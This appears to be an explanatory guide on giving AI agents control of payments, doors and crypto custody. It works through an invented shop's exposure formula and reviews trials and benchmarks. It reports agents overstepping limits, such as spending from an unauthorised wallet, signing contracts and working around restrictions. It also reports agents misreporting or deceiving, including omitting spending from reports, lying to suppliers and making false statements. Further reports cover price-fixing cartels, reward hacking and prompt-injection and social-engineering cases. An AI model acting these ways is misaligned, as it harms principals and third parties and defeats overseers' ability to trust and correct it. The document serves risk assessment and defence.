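# Giving AI systems control of money, physical access and custody of property: risks, limits and safeguards

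## What is handed over and why the risk falls on the person

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a task by calling tools such as a payment service or a door controller. With the right tools, an agent can pay an overdue bill as well as answer questions about it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. The person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Principals have long relied on bookkeepers, caretakers and trustees, and they now give some of the same work to software. Not all of the arrangements that protect them against a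 careless or dishonest employee work for an AI agent.

### Money, doors and property

A principal can hand over three things. The most familiar is authority to spend, as when a household's agent pays the electricity bill each month. The money stays with a bank or card company, which can refuse a payment, delay it or sometimes get it back.

An agent with control of physical access can lock and unlock a door, as when the same household's agent lets in a dog walker at noon. No money moves, but whoever walks in can reach everything behind the door, and an intruder can hurt someone. Connecting agents to such equipment is getting easier. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, cite an August 2026 preview from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of a common software layer that could let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device.

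Custody means holding an asset for someone else, with a duty to keep it safe, account for it and return it. For example, a saver might give an AI agent the private key to their cryptocurrency, which is the secret number that controls the address where the coins are held. Anyone who has that number can move the coins without going through a bank. Because software cannot owe a duty, the duty stays with the person or firm that set up the software, even when the software holds the key.

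A small shop, invented for illustration, has $40,000 in its current account and receives 60 supplier invoices a month totalling $24,000. Six of them exceed $1,000 and together come to $9,000; the other 54 average about $278. A stockroom behind the shop holds $80,000 of goods. The owner also keeps a $50,000 reserve in dollar stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to stay worth one US dollar each, usually backed by dollars or government debt that the issuer holds. The owner is considering giving an AI agent control of the invoices, the stockroom door and the reserve.

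### From instruction to payment

Suppose the owner starts with the invoices and tells the agent to pay each one that matches an order. The language model receives this instruction as text, along with a list of available tools and the input format each one requires. When an invoice for $400 arrives, the model produces more text: the name of the payment tool, the amount, the supplier's account number and a reference. No money has moved yet. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*. Ordinary code takes the structured request, attaches a credential and sends it to the bank. A credential is anything that proves a right to act, such as a password, token, card number or cryptographic key. The bank checks the credential, makes the payment and returns a confirmation, which reaches the model as text. The cycle repeats until the model's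 output contains no further request.

The owner can have ordinary code run between the model's request and the bank's action, to check the amount against the order before any money leaves the account. But the owner's instruction, the supplier's invoice and the bank's confirmation all reach the model as text in one conversation, and this design does not guarantee that the model will treat only the owner's words as instructions.

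How much an agent can do depends on its credentials at least as much as on the quality of its model. Zhu and Cai observe that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while a weak one can hold broad credentials. A credential's scope is the set of actions, amounts, recipients, places and times it permits. Security engineers try to keep scope narrow by following the rule of least privilege, which gives a system only the powers its current task needs. The shop's agent, for example, needs to pay known suppliers, but not to add new ones, open a loan or see the owner's private savings. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to older software, and Booth and colleagues have asked industry the open question of how to set least privilege for a system when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take.

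### Why the bank cannot tell

If the owner gives the agent the shop's online banking password, the agent logs in as the owner. The bank receives the same password and the same kind of payment order as it would from the owner. A keypad lock on the stockroom also opens for the right code, whoever enters it. Many digital keys have the same weakness. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by the institute's identity specialists, explains that long-lived access keys do not prove who is using them, so any person or program that obtains one can use it.

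Banks also look for unusual behaviour, but this is of limited help. Some agents operate a website's buttons and forms as a person would, and telling their actions from the user's is "nearly impossible", according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. In October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that large US banks had found agents inside customers' accounts and often could not establish whether the customer had directed the activity.

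Agents can be given access in better ways than by sharing a password. South contrasts impersonation, in which the agent passes for its principal, with delegation, in which the agent presents a token that names both the principal and the agent. Consumer finance has partly moved in this direction. Budgeting apps once asked customers for their bank logins. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) describes how many now use tokens that do not open the whole account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an intermediary holds the credential instead of the agent, checks what the user approved and carries out only the matching operation.

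A delegation token lets a bank confirm that it is dealing with the shop's agent, but not that the owner wanted this particular payment. *AI Identity* (2026), a study of the available standards, finds that they all verify a container, such as a token or certificate, and that none verifies the purpose of the next action. An agent can therefore pass every check and then make a wrong payment. The main reason to prefer a token to a password is that the token's scope limits how wrong that payment can be.

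### Who is exposed

An owner who gives a clerk the company card also takes a risk, one that employers have long accepted. An owner who uses an AI agent is in a worse position in four ways.

The person bears the loss because an agent has no assets of its own. Whatever goes missing belongs to someone else, usually the principal. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514* quotes Bank of America's warning to customers who share their logins that "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access." Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. Law or contract may later shift part of such a loss to another party, but the principal is normally out of pocket first. Bystanders can lose property as well. If a household's agent opens the door to a thief, the thief may also take the laptop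 of a lodger who never agreed to the arrangement.

The agent does more than the person can check. South projects that a single user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and expects people facing so many permission requests to start approving them by reflex. That reflex is well documented, and NIST compares it to attacks in which criminals flood a phone with login requests until its owner taps "approve". A shop with 60 invoices a month is far below that volume, but one payment can take several tool calls (open the email, find the order, look up the supplier, pay), and an owner who inspected every call would save little time by using an agent.

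An AI system acts faster than the person can react. Suppose a fault makes a shop's AI agent repeat a $400 payment every ten seconds. The agent would empty a $40,000 account in about 17 minutes. A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at five minutes a payment, would need more than eight hours and would probably notice.

Nobody can sue an AI agent, fine it or make it repay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that under existing US law an agent can move money but cannot bear legal responsibility when something goes wrong. A clerk who steals risks a job, savings and a criminal record, and that risk deters much theft in any business. Software has nothing comparable to lose, so the owner has to rely much more on limits set before the agent acts.

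The owner does have far more control over an agent than an employer has over a clerk, because the owner chooses the agent's credentials, writes its instructions and can turn it off. An agent without the private key to the shop's reserve cannot spend the reserve, however capable its model, provided that the key is not stored somewhere the agent can reach. The owner can also withdraw the agent's credentials at any time so that its further actions fail, a step known as revocation. How much these controls protect the owner depends on the set-up. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control, and South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem where one agent has passed its authority on to others. Revocation is much simpler for one agent at one bank, as long as somebody notices in time that it is needed.

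### Error, manipulation and overreach

If $4,000 goes from the shop's account to the wrong destination, the bank statement looks the same whatever the cause. The transfer could have happened in three different ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

A wrong payment may be an honest error, such as when an agent reads $400 as $4,000 or matches an invoice to the wrong supplier. Older software acts on button clicks and completed forms, but an agent often has to work out what its principal wants from a scanned document or a forwarded email thread. Quick and colleagues list badly worded instructions and goals that the user forgot to update among the causes of unwanted transactions. Models also sometimes make tool calls that the task didn't require. Clearer instructions and an automatic comparison of each payment with its order prevent or catch many of these mistakes.

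An outsider may also have caused it. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber-security agencies, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-reading agent to download malicious software. In the shop's case, the small print of an invoice might include a false notice that the supplier has changed banks. Better instructions from the owner do not reliably stop this, because the attacker can write instructions too. A rule outside the model that no email can change a supplier's account number would stop this version of the attack.

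The remaining possibility is that the agent exceeded its instructions while pursuing its task. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left, and the agent moves money from another account to complete the purchase. Without being deceived or making an error in reading or arithmetic, the agent took a step that the task seemed to require but the user had never allowed. According to NIST, agents with broad access may try several unexpected routes to a goal, and even tightly limited ones may find and use forgotten credentials. Giving the agent a credential that cannot reach the second account helps prevent this kind of transfer, but screening emails for hidden instructions does not.

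The three categories overlap, since an injected instruction often works by getting an agent to exceed its real instructions. Some controls also help with all three. A cap on total spending prevents none of these events, but it limits the damage from each, even if the owner never finds out which one occurred.

### Why people delegate anyway

The case for handing over these powers is practical. Quick and colleagues, who interviewed banks, technology firms, consumer groups and others, see real potential for small-business owners who are short of time. For consumers, they describe agents that watch balances and upcoming bills, move money to avoid an overdraft, look for cheaper credit and provide the continuous financial attention that only wealthier people could previously buy. An agent can also open a door at three in the morning, so nobody has to be paid to stay awake. Most delegation seems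 to go roughly as intended. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that even the agents that alarmed the banks were largely following their users' instructions.

The same governments that warn about prompt injection accept that agents can take over repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to consider first whether they could simplify or drop the task, which may carry less risk than automating it with an agent. A shop that pays the same rent every month needs only a standing order. Supplier invoices vary in amount, date and format, so an agent could help with those. At an assumed five minutes each, the shop's 60 illustrative invoices take the owner five hours a month. Handing over only the 54 smaller ones would save four and a half hours. The owner would spend the remaining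 half hour on the six large invoices, which account for $9,000 of the $24,000.

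## Working out the largest possible loss

The shop's 54 smaller invoices total $15,000 a month, but an owner who lets an agent pay them could lose more than that. A credential that works for these invoices usually works for other payments too, and a faulty or manipulated agent may spend more than the shop owes. Exposure is the most a principal can lose before someone notices and stops the agent, and the owner can estimate it before granting any access.

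### A formula for exposure

W = (1 − q) × min(B, l × r × T, D × (⌈T/24⌉ + 1))

| Symbol | Meaning | Shop (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| W | Exposure: the largest loss after any recovery | to be worked out |
| B | Balance within the agent's reach | $40,000 |
| l | Limit per payment | $1,000 |
| r | Payments possible per hour | 10 |
| T | Hours until someone stops the agent | 60 |
| D | Cap per calendar day | none, then $1,500 |
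| q | Share of the loss that the owner can recover | 0 |

The brackets around T/24 mean "round up to a whole number", and "min" means the smallest of the three amounts. The loss stops growing when the money runs out, when someone stops the agent or when the daily cap blocks further payments. Without a daily cap, the third amount does not apply.

Each number should reflect what the credential permits, which may be far more than the agent normally does. The shop pays two or three invoices on a working day, but r is the number the bank would accept. B includes any overdraft and any other account the agent could draw on. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, counts dormant permissions as exposure because an attack can activate them.

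An agent may also find money that nobody meant it to have. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an OpenAI research model that was updating a crypto trading app in June 2026. When it couldn't get free test tokens, it paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were worth very little, but an estimate of B that covered only authorised funds would have left out that wallet.

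T runs from the first bad payment until the agent's credentials stop working, so it includes the time the owner takes to notice. The agent's own reports are a poor basis for estimating T. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) says that in the same incident, the agent left the spending out of its report.

### The shop over a weekend

The shop's agent starts making bad payments at 20:00 on Friday, and the owner stops it at 08:00 on Monday, 60 hours later. On the illustrative figures, the second amount in the formula is $1,000 × 10 × 60, or $600,000. The account holds only $40,000, so all of it can be lost. At $10,000 an hour, it would be gone by midnight on Friday.

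The $1,000 limit does little here because the agent can pay $1,000 again and again. *Agentic Security* (2026) makes the same point about the running costs of AI security-testing tools: n calls that each respect a cap can add up to n times the cap. In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) separate limits on a single transaction from rules that take account of earlier spending, and the shop needs the second kind.

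A cap of $1,500 per calendar day reduces the largest possible loss to $6,000, because the 60-hour weekend touches four calendar days, Friday through Monday. The formula rounds 60 hours up to three days, then adds one because a period can touch one more calendar day than its rounded-up length. Even a two-hour fault can use two days' allowance if it starts at 23:00. A cap measured over any rolling 24 hours would limit the weekend's loss to $4,500.

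The owner could instead give the agent a separate account holding $3,000, which only a person can refill. B and the exposure are then both $3,000, with or without the daily cap. This adds some work, since paying $15,000 of invoices a month would take about five refills.

Automatic refilling removes most of this protection. If the bank tops up the small account whenever it runs low, the agent can drain the main account through it. B is then $40,000 again, and the exposure is $6,000 with the daily cap or $40,000 without it. If the bank instead refills the account to $3,000 only once a day, at midnight, the exposure without a daily cap is $12,000, because the agent could spend the opening $3,000 and three refills.

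A cap belongs in the formula only if something outside the model enforces it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which sets out provable spending limits for agents, reports finding a limit in its own software that looked correct but was not enforced. It suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement. Until the owner has seen the bank refuse a payment above the cap, the safer figure is $40,000.

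At least one AI agent has already lost everything within its reach. Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) describes how an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire wallet after a user claimed that an uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. This appears to be the $250,000 "tip" mentioned earlier. The agent had no transfer limit, and nobody could cancel the payment. The recipient could turn only part of the tokens into cash because few people were buying them. The shop's dollar stablecoins would be much easier to sell.

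### How much comes back

The worked example sets q at zero, which is pessimistic for some losses and about right for others.

| Loss | Way to undo it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The owner disputes the charge, and the card issuer may take the money back from the merchant | Card networks usually allow about four months to dispute; a decision can take weeks or longer |
| Bank transfer | The owner's bank asks the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left | Best within hours; much harder after a few days |
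| Stablecoin transfer | Nobody can reverse it, though the recipient may send it back and some issuers can freeze tokens | Final within seconds or minutes |
| Stolen goods | Police may find them, or an insurer may pay | Weeks or months, and often never |
| Breached home | A new code or lock keeps the intruder out but does not undo theft, injury or lost privacy | Minutes for a new code; never for some of the harm |

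The most encouraging figure for bank transfers comes from the FBI team that tries to freeze stolen money. Security Point Break (2026), a cyber-security news site, reports that the team handled 3,900 cases in 2025 involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. The shop would be wrong to set q at 0.58, because the figure covers only cases that reached the team and counts money frozen rather than money returned. The average case involved about $300,000, and a series of $1,000 payments may get less attention.

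Police recover a much smaller share of stolen goods. The Arkansas Department of Public Safety's *Value of Property Stolen and Recovered* puts recovery in 2024 at 12.2% of the value of stolen merchandise and 3.1% for household goods. The 2025 edition gives 10.8% for merchandise and 0.9% for money. These figures cover only one state, but they suggest that q for the shop's stockroom is about 0.1. The payment limits in the formula don't restrict what thieves can take through a door. If they had time to empty the stockroom, the owner of $80,000 of goods could expect to lose about $71,000 before any insurance.

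Nagaraj and Lee split recoverability, q, into the chance of detecting the harm in time and the chance of repairing it once detected. If the owner had a 50% chance of spotting a bad transfer in time, and the bank could then retrieve 58% of the money, q would be 0.29. If nobody is watching over a weekend, the chance of timely detection is close to zero, and so is q. Recovered money may also arrive after the rent is due. It therefore makes sense to set the limits with q at zero.

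### Four levels of delegation

The owner can also change the exposure by choosing how much the agent may do on its own.

An agent with **read-only** access can see balances and invoices but cannot move money or change anything. It might tell the owner which bills are due and which look wrong. It cannot lose money directly, but false data or planted text can still lead it to give costly advice, as *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, warns. Read-only access also saves the owner the least time, because a person still makes every payment.

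Under a **propose-only** arrangement, the agent prepares a payment and a person approves it. This suits the shop's six large invoices. The protection depends on the owner understanding each request, so it weakens when requests are long, technical or frequent.

**Act within limits.** The agent pays approved recipients without asking, up to fixed amounts. The survey calls the benefit "bounded loss under compromise", meaning that the caps hold even if an attacker controls the agent. It considers this level a good fit for recurring payments. The main danger is a gap in the rules. For example, an agent restricted to approved suppliers could still send money elsewhere if it can edit their bank details. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an agent should act inside its limits, ask at the boundary and, outside them, either refer the matter to a person or do nothing.

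An agent allowed to **act freely** decides and pays without approval for individual actions. This lets it act quickly when prices move within seconds or nobody is available to approve. The survey describes this as the riskiest arrangement for a single agent, requiring professional key storage, continuous monitoring and an immediately accessible kill switch. A shop has little to gain from it, since few invoices need paying within seconds. Free control of the account, the stockroom and the reserve would put $170,000 within the agent's reach.

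The owner can give the agent different levels of authority for different tasks. The agent could pay the 54 small invoices within limits, propose the six large payments for the owner to approve, and have read-only access to the reserve. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that the economic value of agents comes from enlarging the set of actions people can safely delegate, not from maximising autonomy. That seems right for the shop, where limited authority over the small invoices saves most of the work.

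An agent with a low cap can still be unsupervised. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sets out five levels of permitted autonomy and expects most real uses to stay at the lower three, where a person starts or supervises the work. An agent that pays invoices unattended all weekend would probably belong at the fourth level, which the framework says needs much stronger justification. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) ties an agent's budget to how robust it has proved in testing. The agent's weakest result sets the cap, which falls as the tests age. An owner could likewise start with a low cap and raise it only after new tests.

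### When an agent passes work on

An agent can hand part of its task to other agents. If the shop's agent used two helpers and each had its own $1,500 daily cap, the three could spend $4,500 a day. The weekend exposure would rise from $6,000 to $18,000, even though every agent kept to its cap.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a delegation budget to contain this kind of growth. Software outside the model sets and tracks six ceilings:

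- how many times authority may pass from one agent to the next
- the total "blast radius", a score for how much damage the actions could do
- how many irreversible actions the agents may take
- how sensitive the data may be
- how far the agents may combine actions from different domains
- how much computing the task may use

The agent cannot negotiate its limits, and they cannot increase when authority passes from one agent to another. Whatever earlier agents have already used counts against each new agent's limits.

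Muruaga scores each resource from 0 to 1 according to how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse and how sensitive the data is. A calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer record 0.72 and sending an email outside the firm 0.78. An agent's blast-radius ceiling limits the total score it can use, and by default each agent's ceiling is 0.7 times that of the agent above it. Suppose the first agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and changes a calendar entry, using 0.14. Its helper has a ceiling of 0.7, but the 0.14 already used counts against it, leaving 0.56. The helper can edit the shared document, but it cannot open the customer record or send the email, even if an attacker tells it to.

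Muruaga proves that the reachable blast radius never grows along such a chain. A test implementation behaved as expected in all 99 delegation scenarios, with up to eight handovers. All the tests were synthetic, though, and some attacks still got through. In one benchmark, 60% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough. An attacker can also split an attack across two sessions, since each session starts with a clean record. A payment to the wrong supplier would also get through if it stayed within every limit.

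None of the six ceilings sets a budget that agents draw down, but *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, does. It reserves each helper's limit from the parent agent's remaining budget and deducts everything the helper spends from that budget too. Under this rule, the shop's three agents would share one $1,500 allowance, and the weekend exposure would stay at $6,000.

### What a single figure leaves out

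W describes the worst case but not how likely it is. To estimate the expected yearly loss, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) multiplies the number of actions a year by the share that are unsafe, the share of those that get past the controls, and the loss from each. The shop's agent would make 648 small payments a year. If one in 200 were wrong and the controls caught 80% of those, the expected loss at $278 each would be about $180 a year. The owner can use this figure to help decide whether the agent is worth having, and W to check whether the shop could survive the worst case.

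The $180 covers ordinary mistakes, and the paper calculates deliberate abuse separately. Nagaraj and Lee show that multiplying averages can understate the expected loss when there is an attacker. They simulated 500,000 customer sessions with an agent, 3% of which were attacked. An attack made harmful actions more likely, recovery less likely and the reachable damage larger, all at once. Multiplying the average of each factor gave an expected loss of $838 a session, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs were illustrative, so the dollar amounts mean little, but the pattern is a good reason to combine the worst plausible values of T, r and q rather than typical ones.

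Small losses can also add up for longer than the owner expects. If suppliers' invoices crept up by 5% and the agent kept paying them, the shop would lose $750 a month, though no payment would look unusual or break a limit. After a year the loss would be $9,000, more than the loss from the capped weekend, because T would be a year instead of 60 hours. Comparing each supplier's total with the previous year's might catch this, but checking individual payments is unlikely to.

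A bank or software company that runs many agents cannot assume that their losses will average out either. In the same simulation, 256 agents needed a buffer of $153 each against bad outcomes when their faults were independent, but $782 each when they shared an underlying model, because they tended to fail together.

The formula also counts only the principal's money, so it leaves out harm to other people, such as a lodger whose laptop disappears, a customer whose address leaks or anyone who meets an intruder. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars, and that a reserve of money cannot repair irreversible harm. They count irrevocable payments as irreversible harm, which seems too strong for a shop that could replace $3,000 from its savings. Their argument holds for a leaked address or an injury, and the owner would do better to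 list such harms separately and withhold the access that makes them possible.

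## Judging whether a system is fit for the job

The expected loss of $180 a year is based on the assumption that one payment in 200 would be wrong. A model's maker can't supply the real error rate, because it also depends on the shop's invoices, tools and instructions. The owner can learn which mistakes to look for from published trials in which AI agents ran small businesses, but has to run a trial at the shop to measure its error rate.

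### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, kept notes on its cash and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

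Claudius lost money running the shop. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Its worst loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When a customer pointed out that nearly everyone who used the shop qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. That last mistake is the most worrying for anyone who wants an agent to pay invoices, because nobody tricked the agent into it and a false account number can misdirect a whole payment.

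The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a business that had moved to the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, opened in New York and London, and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. The researchers changed the tools along with the model, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The agent could now see what every item had cost, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time before quoting either to a customer.

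Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always check with a person before buying. Purchasing therefore stayed at the propose-only level, and the better results are weak evidence of how the agent would have handled unattended payments.

Anthropic also added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half. But the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A shop owner who has one agent check another's payments should at least run the checker on a different model, and should also count how often it refuses.

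Employees kept finding ways to mislead both agents. Since 1958, US law has banned contracts that fix the future price of onions, but the two agents were ready to sign one until an employee told them about the ban. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. Another employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the supervisor, and Claudius ended up announcing that a colleague was now the chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful.

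Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break a machine in their newsroom, and they found several ways to get its stock for free. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The episode is evidence of what happens when many people can talk to an agent that controls money and have a reason to mislead it. It doesn't predict how an agent would treat ordinary suppliers, because the reporters were trying to break the machine.

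### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs began a higher-stakes project in 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on 1 April and is run by Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna received $100,000, a company credit card, internet access and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the merchandise, advertised jobs and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, at $7,500 a month.

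Andon Labs kept some protections. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff, who can step in. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) quotes the company's assurance that it formally employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay.

After five months, $61,186 of the $100,000 was left, according to *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* in the Russian magazine Профиль. *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), from the German retail news site etailment, puts revenue at about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs owed Anthropic for using the model. Sales therefore covered the software but not the rent, wages or stock.

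The reported causes were all ordinary bad judgement. Luna priced a history book at $48 when it normally sells for $25, and within two weeks of the shop's opening Luna had placed large unnecessary orders, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported. Many new shops lose money, and Andon Labs had no similar shop under a human manager for comparison, so the figures don't establish that a person would have done better. But the shop lost nearly $7,800 a month through decisions that Luna had the authority to make, and a cap on single payments would have stopped few of them.

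OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the store, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry is a brief AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for any one of these events. Checking an agent's account of its work against bank and delivery records is still a practical precaution for an owner.

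The shop became widely known in August 2026, when *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the shop had dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy, but the text had dropped out of its limited working memory, and the lateness went on for months. An Andon Labs manager eventually prompted Luna to look for the policy.

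IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* says that Luna first suggested a formal warning. Профиль reports that the manager then told Luna the worker had already had several formal talks, and asked it to consider whether this was the right place for them. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, admitted that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. The agent's advice changed after it received new information and a strong hint, so an owner who asks an agent "this invoice is fine, isn't it?" should not treat the answer as an independent check.

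When left alone, the agents mostly agreed to requests. The Chinese news site 虎嗅's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) reports that Luna and Mona (the agent running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm) approved all 26 leave requests they received. One approval closed the San Francisco shop for a day, even though the employee had offered to come in. Luna also agreed to let an employee work every day for a month, which according to the article would have broken a local labour law, and people had to intervene.

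Mona's café opened in mid-April 2026. Many Swedish businesses asked for BankID, a digital ID that people use and an AI agent cannot have. *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Ведомости, describes how Mona signed a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with the supplier Vattenfall instead of finding the cheapest offer. A payment limit protects poorly against this kind of mistake. If the illustrative shop's agent signed a three-year contract at $300 a month, every bill would be under the $1,000 limit, but the owner would have committed to paying $10,800. An owner therefore needs to decide separately whether an agent may sign contracts and whether it may make payments.

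### Simulated businesses

Testing an agent in a real shop is slow and expensive, and each shop shows only one way events could have gone. Andon Labs therefore also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent handles stock, prices, daily fees and negotiations for a simulated year, and some suppliers are adversarial. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

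In the latest published contest, three models ran competing vending machines in a simulation and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

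*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published by Andon Labs in June 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. The model also planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The results are a warning against choosing a model by its profits, although no real supplier lost anything and a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a simulation. The score is based on money, so a model can raise it through a lie or a cartel that would expose a real owner to a lawsuit. According to etailment, Petersson has said that more ruthless models were more profitable in tests. An agent that only pays invoices rarely negotiates, but if the owner later lets it haggle over prices,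 the trial should include reading what it tells suppliers.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

A business trial measures poor judgement and disobedience together. Some other evidence shows more directly whether agents stay within their instructions.

The evidence closest to the shop's situation comes from the agents that large US banks found in customers' accounts. Mills found that these agents were largely following their users' instructions, which is mildly reassuring but does not give an error rate. Banks often cannot tell whether the customer directed a payment, so they cannot count how often agents act without permission.

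Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases outside banking in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These cases don't measure how agents handle money, but working around a restriction would matter a great deal at the shop, because a bank's refusal to make a payment is also a restriction.

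The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, does provide rates. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose. The test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

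*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that researchers asked to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. At the bottom of the ranking, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences between models mean less than these large ones because the estimates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

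The equivalent at the shop might be an agent that cannot match an invoice to an order and edits the order until they agree. The payment would then pass the owner's automatic check. The owner could not estimate how often this would happen by multiplying 0.8% by the shop's 54 payments, because the test's scenarios contain loopholes and most supplier invoices probably don't. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Gray Swan believes cheating when little is at stake is a sign of worse problems when more is at stake. Faisal cites some support from Anthropic research from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Nobody has shown how closely the rates in tests match those in payments.

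Different tests can also give very different cheating rates for the same model. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for shortcuts such as copying a competitor's work or finding a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure. The next-best model on CheatBench scored 39%. The owner can reasonably use such rankings to rule out the worst models before a trial, but not to replace the trial. A model that rarely cheats may also still be easy for an outsider to fool. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's separate test of prompt injection, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's had cheated less.

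### Running a trial

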